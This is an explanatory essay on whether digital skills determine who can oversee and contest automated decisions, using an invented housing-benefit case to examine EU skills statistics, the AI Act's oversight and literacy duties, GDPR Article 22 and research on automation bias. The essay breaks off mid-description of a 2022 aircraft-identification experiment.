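# Digital Skills and the Ability to Oversee Automated Decisions

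## Who oversees an automated decision and which skills it takes

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely settles through a score or recommendation. Banks make such decisions about loans, employers about job applicants and public offices about benefits. *Digital inequalities 3.0* (Robinson, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) also lists child protection, healthcare, insurance and prison sentencing. These systems make mistakes, and the law relies on people to catch them through human oversight, which means monitoring a system, judging its outputs and intervening when they are wrong. Staff do part of this work for the organisation that runs the system. The rest falls to the people the decisions are about, because a wrong result that staff miss will usually stand unless those people notice, understand and challenge it.

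An invented but ordinary case shows where digital skills might matter. Marta, who cleans offices, applies for housing benefit in March. The benefits office runs every application through a system bought from a software company, which estimates the risk that an applicant has understated her income. Marta changed employers in January, and one of the two firms reported her wages twice. The system adds both reports together and gives her a high risk score. A caseworker with forty more files to close that day opens hers, sees a red flag and an income above the limit, and confirms the refusal. Marta gets a letter that gives the reason as "income above the limit" and doesn't mention the score. The last paragraph gives her a month to ask for a review through the office's website.

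The caseworker could have opened the wage records behind the flag, and Marta could still ask for the review. Different things determine whether each of them does so.

### Who "the user" is

People often speak of "the user" of these systems, but in Marta's case that could mean almost anyone involved. The software company is the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service. The benefits office is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, as a bank or an employer might. The caseworker is the operator, who supervises the system for the deployer and may accept or reject its output. Marta is the affected person, whom the decision is about. She uses the office's website, but she didn't choose the scoring system and may not know it exists.

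So whether "the user" is competent to oversee the system depends on which of them is meant. A deployer is an organisation, so its competence depends less on any one person's computer skills than on whom it hires, what it teaches them, how many files it expects them to close in a day, and whether it ever checks a sample of refusals against the facts.

The operator intervenes through an override, which means rejecting or replacing the system's output. He can make two kinds of error. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, as the caseworker did with Marta's score. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as he would if he cleared an applicant who really had hidden a second income. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output too readily and discount evidence against it, leads to over-reliance. The number of overrides is a poor measure of an operator's skill, because an operator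 who rejected every output would avoid accepting wrong ones but would also reject every correct one.

Marta cannot override the decision, but she can contest it, which means formally challenging it and asking the office to review and change it. The caseworker sees the score and hundreds of other files, but he does not know how much she earned in January. Marta does, but she knows nothing about the score. The caseworker may not understand the system much better than she does. Robinson and colleagues thought the new sorting mechanisms were opaque to the people they sort and to all but the most sophisticated of the professionals who produce them.

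### Skills, knowledge and resources

Digital skills are the ability to use devices, online services and digital information for practical purposes. Marta uses them to log in to the benefits portal, download her file and upload her payslips. To realise that a system scored her, she also needs algorithm awareness, which is knowing that a computer system is selecting, scoring or deciding in a given setting. AI literacy goes beyond this to knowing how AI systems work and fail, and being able to use that knowledge when judging them. With some AI literacy, Marta might suspect that a system that uses payroll records can count one twice, and the caseworker would not mistake a high risk score for a finding of fraud. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject the decision is about, such as medicine, credit or benefits law. Here it means knowing which wages count and what the limit is.

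One person can easily have some of these skills and lack others. A retired benefits adviser who has never managed to log in to the portal might spot the double entry within a minute of seeing it on paper. A nineteen-year-old who does everything on her phone might upload the right documents in five minutes but not know what to object to. Familiarity with AI products is also a poor guide to whether someone can oversee a decision. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 65% of internet users aged 16 to 24 used generative AI tools in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. These figures measure use, and someone can ask a chatbot for recipes every day without learning anything about how a risk score goes wrong.

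Skills are separate from resources, which include time, money, a letter in a language one reads, and somebody to help. Writers on the digital divide often treat the two together, with good reason, because the same people tend to lack both. Pajuste, in *The Digital Divide*, puts income, employment and education under one heading, noting that poor households often cannot afford devices or a reliable connection and that people with little education may lack the skills to use them. For Marta, these problems need different remedies. A course in using the portal does not help her if she has no free evening before the deadline. Lacking either skills or resources also makes it harder to gain the other. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) counts language among the barriers to learning digital skills, and adds that keeping them up to date takes time and resources that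 many people may not have.

Help is an unusual resource because it lets a person rely on someone else's skills. If Marta's daughter reads the letter and logs in for her, the challenge goes in on time even though Marta's own skills haven't changed. So if a step "requires" digital skills, somebody must have them, but not necessarily the affected person.

### What the surveys measure

Most European figures on digital skills come from an indicator that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, organises around DigComp, the EU's framework for describing digital competence. Eurostat's *Skills for the digital age* (2024) lists the five areas: information and data literacy, communication and collaboration, digital content creation, problem solving, and safety. Every two years, Eurostat's household survey records which activities on a list people have carried out, in most countries during the first three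 months of the year. The list includes sending e-mails, using a spreadsheet, managing access to personal data, checking facts and changing software settings. Eurostat classes anyone who has done at least one activity in every area as having "at least basic" digital skills. It assumes, without testing them, that people who have done an activity have the skill for it, and describes the indicator as a proxy.

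This is a low bar for catching a wrong decision. Of the activities named, checking facts is probably the closest to finding an error in a refusal letter. The European Commission reports that 29% of people aged 16 to 74 verified information online in 2025. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, puts the share with at least basic digital skills at 60.4%. By a rough calculation, even if all the fact-checkers are among the 60.4%, more than half of the people with "at least basic" skills had not done any checking and had qualified through other activities.

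The 60.4% who reach the basic level are up from 56% in 2023. According to Eurostat, 93% of people went online at least once a week in 2025, so about a third of the population is online but falls short of the basic level. The EU wants 80% to reach that level by 2030. Misheva (2026), in *State of the Digital Decade 2026*, a summary of the Commission's report of that name, expects 68% by then on current trends and 80% only in 2037. She also points out that the target predates the spread of AI, so meeting it might still leave people without the competence they need in practice.

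Digital skills differ widely by age. Almost three quarters of 16- to 24-year-olds had at least basic skills in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus trails EU average in young people's digital skills* (2026). In Eurostat's 2023 breakdown, which includes older people, the share was 70% at ages 16 to 34 and 28% at ages 65 to 74. Education made a slightly larger difference that year. Among people with high formal education, 80% had basic skills, compared with 34% of those with little or none. This gap varies widely between countries. It was 66 percentage points in Portugal and 12 in Estonia, so little formal education does not have to mean weak digital skills.

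The evidence on income is less precise. Eurostat's article has no split by income, and Misheva reports lower rates among people from poorer backgrounds but gives no figures. In Britain, the Good Things Foundation's *Digital Nation* reports that people who are offline are 2.5 times more likely to be on a low income, but being offline reflects access as much as skill. A poor tenant with a cheap smartphone may well do everything on Eurostat's list.

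Young people are among the most digitally skilled, but they have less occasion to use those skills in dealing with the state than people aged 25 to 64. Eurostat found that 50% of internet users aged 25 to 64 had looked up information on public authorities' websites in 2025, compared with 41% of those aged 16 to 24 and 37% of those aged 65 to 74.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, does test adults' skills. According to Schleicher, its director for education and skills, the 2023 round of its adult skills survey tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries on literacy, numeracy and "adaptive problem solving". These skills may be closer to what Marta needs, though none is a digital skill in the sense used here. OECD's *PIAAC proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* describes Level 3 in literacy as the ability to interpret, evaluate and integrate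 information across complex or lengthy texts, which fairly describes reading a refusal against the rules it cites. On average across the OECD, 60% of adults with tertiary education reach that level, compared with 12% of those who did not finish upper secondary school.

Adaptive problem solving concerns problems that change while a person is working on them, as an appeal does when the office asks for a new document halfway through. Across the OECD, 5% of adults reach Level 4 or above, according to Madan, an Israeli website that quotes findings from the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024). People at that level can cope with an unexpected change even when it forces them to rethink the whole problem. The survey classes nearly 20% of adults as low performers in all three domains, from 7% in Japan to 44% in Chile. These adults struggle with simple texts and basic arithmetic, so a clearer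 website would not help them much with a calculation of countable income.

### From a wrong decision to a corrected one

Researchers separate gaps in access to technology from gaps in skill, and both from gaps in what people achieve with it. Mazzoni, Botta and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of the Digital Transformation on Different Social Groups*, observe that the gaps in achievement remain relatively unexplored, for want of data and of validated theory connecting skills to outcomes. Getting a wrong decision reversed is an achievement of this kind. The connection is easier to examine once the affected person's route is split into steps:

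P(corrected) = P(notices) × P(finds the error, having noticed) × P(contests, having found it) × P(wins, having contested)

Noticing here means realising that a computer system made or shaped the decision. Each later probability applies only to people who reached that step, so the probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps depend on one another. The figures below are invented and describe 1,000 people with good skills and 1,000 with poor skills, all of whom have received a wrong decision.

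| Step | Skilled: chance | Skilled: people left | Unskilled: chance | Unskilled: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 0.8 | 800 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Finds the error | 0.6 | 480 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Contests | 0.5 | 240 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Wins | 0.5 | 120 | 0.5 | 12 |

A skilled person has a 12% chance of a correction and an unskilled person 1.2%. The difference is tenfold because skilled people are twice as likely to notice, twice as likely to find the error and two and a half times as likely to contest, and these advantages multiply. Both groups win half the time at the review itself, so a reviewer who looked only at her own cases might wrongly conclude that skill made no difference.

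Suppose the office now tells everyone that a system scored them. The chance of noticing becomes 1 for both groups, and the chance of a correction rises to 15% for the skilled and 3% for the unskilled. This narrows the relative inequality, since the skilled were ten times as likely to get a correction and are now five times as likely, but it widens the absolute gap from 10.8 to 12 percentage points. These gains are probably overestimated, because the 0.6 and the 0.3 describe people who noticed unaided, and people who learn of the system only from a notice may be worse at finding the error.

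A different reform would help the unskilled more on these numbers. If an adviser filed a challenge for everyone who had found an error, the chance of contesting would become 1, and the results would be 24% and 6%. Making a step certain divides the result by that step's old probability, so the largest gain comes from fixing the step where most people drop out. These figures are invented, so we would need evidence to know which step that is in practice.

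The chance of winning is zero if no review exists or if the reviewer never departs from the score. The product is then zero for everybody, however good they are at noticing and finding errors.

Marta might skip a step in this chain and ask for a review simply because she knows the income figure is wrong, without ever suspecting a computer. The chain also starts only after a caseworker has let the error through. If caseworkers catch 30 of every 100 wrong refusals, whoever the applicant is, skilled applicants would get 8.4 of the remaining 70 reversed and unskilled applicants 0.84, for totals of about 38 and 31. Most corrections would then depend on the caseworker's skill and available time rather than on the applicant's skill.

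### Three meanings of "determine"

The claim that digital skills determine who can oversee automated decisions might mean that the skills are necessary, so that nobody succeeds without them, or sufficient, so that everybody who has them succeeds. It might also mean only that they make success more likely.

In the invented example, skill is not necessary for getting a correction, since 12 of the 1,000 unskilled people get one. It is also far from sufficient, since 880 of the skilled people do not. But skill makes a correction ten times as likely. A tenfold difference in who gets a wrongly refused benefit back would be a serious matter, while a difference of a tenth would hardly justify a policy. We therefore need to know how much skill changes the odds, which may differ from step to step.

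Digital skills can still be necessary at a single step. If the office takes review requests only through its website, somebody has to be able to use the website, but not if it also takes them by telephone or at a counter. Whether contesting a decision requires digital skills therefore depends partly on how the office accepts requests, which it could change at short notice. Skills are most plainly insufficient in the operator's case. A caseworker who knows benefits law thoroughly and understands the scoring system will still miss the double entry if he has two minutes for the file and never opens the wage records.

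It is hardest to show that digital skills change a person's odds of getting a wrong decision corrected, because people with better digital skills usually differ in other ways too. ITU (2025), the United Nations telecommunications agency, finds that educational attainment is the strongest predictor of digital skills, and the OECD's literacy results follow education just as closely. People who are good with computers therefore also tend to read official letters better, and if they get more decisions corrected, their reading may be the reason. Researchers could compare people with the same schooling but different digital skills. A better test would be to train some people at random and see whether more of them get wrong decisions reversed. If lessons in using the portal made no difference, digital skills would predict success without causing it.

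## What the law assumes overseers and affected people can do

The EU's main law on systems like the one that scored Marta is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which would include the one her benefits office uses. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates (Annex I). The others serve uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and public services. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

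The Act mostly tells organisations what to do, but several of its provisions work only if particular people have particular abilities. For each provision, we can ask whose ability that is and who has to supply it. (The Act itself uses "operator" for companies such as providers, deployers and importers, not for supervisors like Marta's caseworker.)

### The caseworker

Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which in Marta's case is the software company. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Under paragraph 4, the system must enable those people to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it well enough to detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output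 in any particular case, and to stop the system.

The abilities on this list are all part of AI literacy. None of them concerns housing benefit, so the caseworker could have them all and still lack the domain expertise to judge Marta's claim.

The software company can help the caseworker only indirectly, by building warnings and explanations into his screen and by telling the benefits office what to arrange. Article 14(3) accepts either kind of measure, or both. The company must enable the abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot of room to argue about how much help is enough.

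The benefits office has its own duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). This duty is broader than Article 14(4). Competence can include knowledge of benefits law, because the Act does not restrict it to knowledge of AI. A caseworker who knows the law thoroughly but needs his manager's signature for every override lacks authority, and one who has nobody to ask about a strange score lacks support.

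The Act doesn't define how much of any of these is "necessary". An inspector who thought the caseworker's forty remaining files were too many would have to argue that time is part of the necessary support. The office could reply that Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. I expect the inspector would have the stronger argument in an extreme case, but the Act doesn't specify how many files would make a case extreme.

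The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14(5), at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it. Applicants for housing benefit have no equivalent right to a second check. EU or national law can lift the two-person requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

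### The applicant

The Act's definition of AI literacy includes people affected by AI systems, such as Marta. Article 3(56), as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers the skills, knowledge and understanding that let "providers, deployers and affected persons" deploy AI systems in an informed way and become aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. Marta doesn't deploy anything, so only the part about awareness applies to her, and awareness is less than she needs. She could know that AI systems sometimes harm people without being able to tell whether this one has harmed her.

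Article 26(11) addresses Marta's first problem, that the refusal letter does not mention the score. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. Article 26(7) separately requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Neither paragraph requires the deployer to check that anyone has understood the notice. Marta would learn that a system was involved but would have to work out for herself why that matters.

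Article 86 gives an affected person the right to an explanation if she asks for one. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the conditions. The deployer must have based its decision on the output of an Annex III system (other than one for critical infrastructure), and the decision must have legal effects on her or affect her in a similarly significant way. She must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

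To use this right, Marta has to know that it exists, connect her refusal with the system and ask the right office for an explanation. She then has to compare the answer with what she knows about her own wages. The Act does not specify to whom an explanation must be clear. Suppose the office tells her that the system flagged her file and that her income was above the limit. This arguably covers the system's role and the main element of the decision, but she still could not see that the system had counted one employer twice. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC says it wants Article 86 to enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. An explanation that didn't help Marta object would not meet that standard.

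The table puts these provisions side by side. The dates are for Annex III systems.

| Provision | Whose ability | What it assumes they can do | Who must supply what | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3(56), definition of AI literacy | Providers, deployers and affected persons | Deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks | A definition only, so no duty to supply anything | 2 February 2025 |
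| Article 4, AI literacy | Staff and others who run or use AI for the organisation | Understand AI to some unspecified level | Provider and deployer must support its development | 2 February 2025, in its present wording 27 July 2026 |
| Article 14(4), oversight | Operator | Understand, monitor and interpret the system, remain aware of automation bias, override and stop | Provider, through design and information | 2 December 2027 |
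| Article 26(2), oversight staff | Operator | Supervise competently and with authority | Deployer, through selection, training and support | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26(11), notice | Affected person | Grasp why the system's involvement matters | Deployer supplies the notice, nobody the understanding | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86, explanation | Affected person | Ask for an explanation and use it | Deployer supplies the explanation, nobody the skill to use it | 2 August 2026, with doubtful effect before December 2027 |

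Some organisation always has a duty concerning the operator's abilities. For the affected person, the deployer has to provide information, and the Act assumes that she can use it. In Marta's case, the Act helps her notice the system and perhaps find the error, but the rules on contesting the decision are mostly in other laws.

### The rewritten duty to teach AI literacy

Article 4 is the only provision in the table that covers every AI system, whether high-risk or not. Until 27 July 2026, providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and other people running or using AI for them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then replaced this wording. Providers and deployers now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy".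 The regulation also added that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

The legislators gave their reasons in recital 8, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Stakeholders had told them that a stringent duty to ensure sufficient literacy would not suit every kind of provider and deployer. The legislators also cited data showing that such duties create an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms, and wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and possible penalties.

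This argument has some merit. The same article covered a bakery with five employees that uses a chatbot to answer e-mails and a bank that scores a million borrowers, and it's hard to see what the public gains from inspecting the bakery's training records. The old duty was also weaker than its critics and defenders might assume, since the phrase "to their best extent" meant that it already required only an effort. An office that trained its staff seriously and still had one badly informed caseworker would probably have complied.

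But the change removes a useful test. Under the old wording, an inspector could ask whether a caseworker knew enough for the decisions he supervised. Under the new one, an office that offers everybody a half-hour video can argue that it has supported the development of AI literacy, even if nobody learned much from it. The reasons given in recital 8 concern the burden on employers. They include no finding that staff already knew enough, or that the old duty had failed to teach them anything. The legislators wrote in recital 2 that consultations had called for simpler rules "without reducing the level of protection". Findings of that kind would be needed to show that the new Article 4 achieves this.

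For high-risk systems, much of the answer depends on Article 26(2), which the Omnibus did not change. The benefits office can point to the course it offered as evidence that it met Article 4, but Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence and training. A course that taught the caseworker nothing would therefore not be enough. The new sentence about not guaranteeing any specific level begins with "This obligation", meaning the one in Article 4, so it gives the office no obvious excuse under Article 26(2).

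Nothing comparable protects Marta, since neither the software company nor the benefits office has to teach her anything. Article 4 requires organisations to consider the people on whom they will use a system, but only when deciding how to train their own staff. The new paragraphs oblige the European Commission and the member states to help providers and deployers with this training, including by publishing examples of how to comply. The AI Board, which brings the member states together, must adopt recommendations. In recital 8, the legislators mention the skills of "other affected persons" and suggest two frameworks that governments could draw on. One is DigComp, the framework behind Eurostat's skills indicator. The other concerns AI literacy in primary and secondary schools, so a school programme might eventually reach Marta's daughter.

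### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 14 and 26, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus sets 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only provision in the table that requires Marta's benefits office to do anything about its caseworkers' competence.

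The wait will be longer for many systems, because Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that reached the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The legislators explained in recital 39 that this exemption covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. If a company first sells a credit-scoring model to one bank in 2027, a second bank could install the same model in 2029 and the exemption would still apply, so long as the design had not changed. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If Marta's office keeps its present software unchanged, it may not have to meet the competence standard in Article 26(2) until then.

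The standard will not cover some systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider decides this itself, before selling the system and without an authority checking the decision first. They also point out that a system meant only to support a human decision may still sway it through automation bias. Once the provider has classified the system as not high-risk, Article 14 does not apply, so its warning about automation bias is not required even though users might need it. The gap is narrower for scores like Marta's, because Article 6(3) does not allow the exemption for systems that profile people.

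The start date for Article 86 is harder to establish. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it as 2 August 2026. This fits A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which says that the remaining provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on that day. The Omnibus postponed only the three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Formally, then, the Omnibus did not delay the right to an explanation to December 2027 along with the high-risk duties.

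People may not be able to use the right in Article 86 yet. It covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, has been postponed. One could argue that the right applies anyway because Annex III already makes it clear enough which systems the legislators meant, but Article 111(2) makes that argument harder to defend. Every system in use today reached the market before December 2027, and on a literal reading the Act will bind the organisations behind those systems only if the design later changes or, for public authorities, by August 2030. A court might read the two articles together more generously, but I think the right is very weak for now, and Marta would be unwise to rely on it alone.

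Even once the EU AI Act's right to an explanation clearly applies, it may add little, because Article 86(3) limits it to cases where no other EU law already provides it. A contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that it may remain secondary to the equivalent right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

### Why awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce

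Article 14(4) includes a duty to keep operators aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they doubt the duty will be easy to enforce.

The Act gives the explicit duty on automation bias to the provider, but many of its causes are outside the provider's control. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, training, whether the person is accountable for the outcome, and how the screen presents information. The software company designs the screen and writes the instructions, but it cannot reduce the caseworker's forty files or let him go home when he is tired. The benefits office could do both, yet its oversight duty in Article 26(2) does not mention automation bias.

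Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could close this gap by interpretation. They argue that if the legislators considered automation bias important enough to name in Article 14, the competence and training that Article 26(2) requires should include awareness of it, at least where the deployer controls the causes. They present this reading as plausible but not settled, and it seems plausible to me. The result would still be strange if deployers only had to make people aware of the bias, because giving the caseworker twenty files instead of forty might reduce his automation bias without making him any more aware of it.

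Providers may also treat the duty as merely a requirement to add a warning. A sentence on the login screen about the dangers of over-reliance would technically inform the caseworker, but he would probably soon stop reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their view, a provider should have to show that its measures work, and a breach could bring a substantial fine.

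The authorities would then have to prove that the measures had failed. Awareness is a state of mind, but courts can establish states of mind, as they do with intent in criminal trials. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that automation bias could serve as evidence that the measures had not worked. But a single wrong decision will rarely establish that bias. Suppose the system gets 5 of every 100 files wrong and the caseworker confirms all 100. He was right to confirm 95 of them, and he could explain any one of the other five by a missing payslip or a confusing record. The five together look more suspicious, but finding them means reworking all 100 files. He might also have made the same mistakes without the score, so the investigator would need some idea of how he decides without it.

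Researchers usually test for automation bias by running experiments, and an authority could in principle recreate the caseworker's conditions and test him. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive. A standard test for automation bias might help one day, but they note that psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias predicts behaviour. That leaves expert witnesses, who could review the caseworker's working conditions, including what he had been told about the system and how long time stamps show he spent on each file. Article 26(6) of the Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, but the minimum is only six months, so the best evidence may be gone if a dispute takes a year to reach an expert.

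Their other difficulty is that one has to know the right answer before calling a decision biased. They borrow a hiring example in which a provider states that its system treats groups fairly if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%, which fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter could reasonably judge the process fair. EU discrimination law does not adopt the 80% figure. If the recruiter accepts the list, it's hard to say whether she over-relied on the system or disagreed with its provider about fairness.

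This objection is weaker in Marta's case, because the bank statements will show whether her employer paid her the money twice. The lack of a right answer is a much bigger problem for judgements about fairness, suitability or risk than for errors of fact, and many wrong refusals probably involve errors of fact. In both kinds of case, it is still difficult to prove *why* the caseworker missed the error.

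A strict duty could also lead people to reject correct advice too often. The Act names over-reliance but not under-reliance, so a provider worried about fines has a reason to design a system that encourages operators to reject its advice. Some applicants would then be turned down when the system had correctly favoured them. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI, possibly through a checklist of known causes of over-reliance and remedies that psychologists have verified. A checklist would give inspectors something observable to check, but standard-setters would have to keep it up to date. The law does not settle the empirical question of how often trained staff over-rely on AI.

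### The right to contest, in the EU and elsewhere

Marta's clearest right to challenge an automated decision in EU law comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by statute. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or the person's consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automated decision, as may well be the case for a public benefit, the statute must provide suitable safeguards of its own.

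Article 22(3) doesn't specify what the human who intervenes must know. It also assumes that the affected person has a point of view to express. Marta needs to know about the wages to have one, and the provision creates no duty to help her find out.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person confirmed it. They cite the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment about a German credit-scoring company, and take from it the test of whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. So a deployer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with a trained operator who knows about automation bias, and still be making an automated decision under the GDPR. This helps Marta, because the office cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a caseworker confirm her refusal.

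The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, in the same package as the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR amendments when the Omnibus took effect.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by 2 December 2026, will give more specific protection to couriers and drivers who work through apps. Platforms will need enough staff to oversee automated decisions, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing so, which Article 26(2) of the AI Act does not expressly do. A caseworker who fears a bad appraisal for slowing down the queue might value such protection more than further training.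 Workers will be able to ask a competent contact person to explain a decision, and they can also request a human review.

Britain, by contrast, has given organisations more freedom to make automated decisions, under rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by significant decisions must still be given information about them and be able to make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These safeguards apply only when a decision had no "meaningful human involvement".

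California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology define what counts as human involvement. They cover businesses, not benefits offices, and gave those already using the technology until 1 January 2027 to comply. The person involved must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. These requirements are much like a shorter version of Articles 14(4) and 26(2) of the EU's AI Act. But in the EU, deployers must provide competent supervision and the Act's other protections still apply, whereas a California business whose reviewer meets the definition is no longer considered to be using automated decision-making technology, so the rules don't require it to give customers notice or an opt-out. The business therefore has an incentive to describe its reviewers as competent, and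 customers can't easily check whether they are.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sets stricter requirements for decisions that could do more harm. A department must assess the impact of a system before using it. Staff training requirements increase with the impact level, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels. Departments also have to tell people how they can challenge a decision. Like the European rules, the directive requires training for officials but leaves applicants to rely on the skills they already have.

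## Whether knowing more about AI makes people better judges of its advice

The AI Act's provisions on literacy and oversight are based on the assumption that a caseworker who knows how AI systems fail will be better at noticing when one has failed. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption by giving people a decision to make, showing them advice from a computer and recording how they use it.

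### Counting good and bad overrides

Suppose an automated system at a benefits office gets 10 of 100 files wrong. Two caseworkers, Ines and Paul, each check all 100 files and override 10 decisions. The system only answers yes or no, so each override either corrects an error or introduces one. Ines corrects 8 errors and introduces 2, so 4 files end up wrong, 2 with errors she missed and 2 with errors she introduced. Paul corrects 1 error and introduces 9, which leaves 18 files wrong.

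| | Ines | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Correct results spoiled, out of 90 | 2 | 9 |
| Over-reliance (wrong results accepted) | 20% | 90% |
| Under-reliance (correct results rejected) | 2% | 10% |
| Files wrong at the end | 4 | 18 |

The office would do better without Paul, because the system alone makes only 10 errors. A manager who counted overrides would miss this and think the two reviewers equally vigilant. Paul overrides 10% of the wrong results and 10% of the correct ones, which is what he could expect from picking ten files at random. Overriding more files in the same way would make things worse, because someone who overrides a share *q* of the files at random can expect 10(1 − *q*) + 90*q* = 10 + 80*q* wrong files. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overridden results are wrong.

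Measuring judgement therefore requires rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance, but researchers don't always report both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance, so at least five measured only over-reliance of the two. In those experiments, a course that taught people to distrust all AI advice would look like a success.

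Psychologists have a single number for the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, called sensitivity and written *d′*. In this example it is

*d′* = *z*(share of errors overridden) − *z*(share of correct results overridden)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Ines scores about 2.9. Paul scores exactly 0, and he would still score 0 if he overrode half of the files at random or almost none.

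Agreeing with a system also isn't the same as relying on it. If Ines would have refused an application anyway, her agreement with the system's refusal doesn't show how she treats its advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants therefore decided on their own first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. Researchers can then look only at disagreements and measure how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues proposed these two measures in 2023, and about half of the experiments in the review use them.

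In most of these experiments, people make their own decision before they see the advice, whereas Marta's caseworker sees the red flag on his screen when he opens the file. The experiments therefore probably make people look like better judges of advice than they would be in his position. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) mentions earlier work that used making people decide first as one of the remedies for over-reliance.

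Asking people how much they trust a system is relatively easy, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that the answers don't show whether people rely on the system when they should. For example, a caseworker can trust a system highly because it usually agrees with him.

### Nine thousand people and some aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people's background in AI changes how they treat its advice. In 2022, they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, Japan, China and Russia. Far more people have used AI tools since then.

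Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from a few features, such as the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, whether they described this adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

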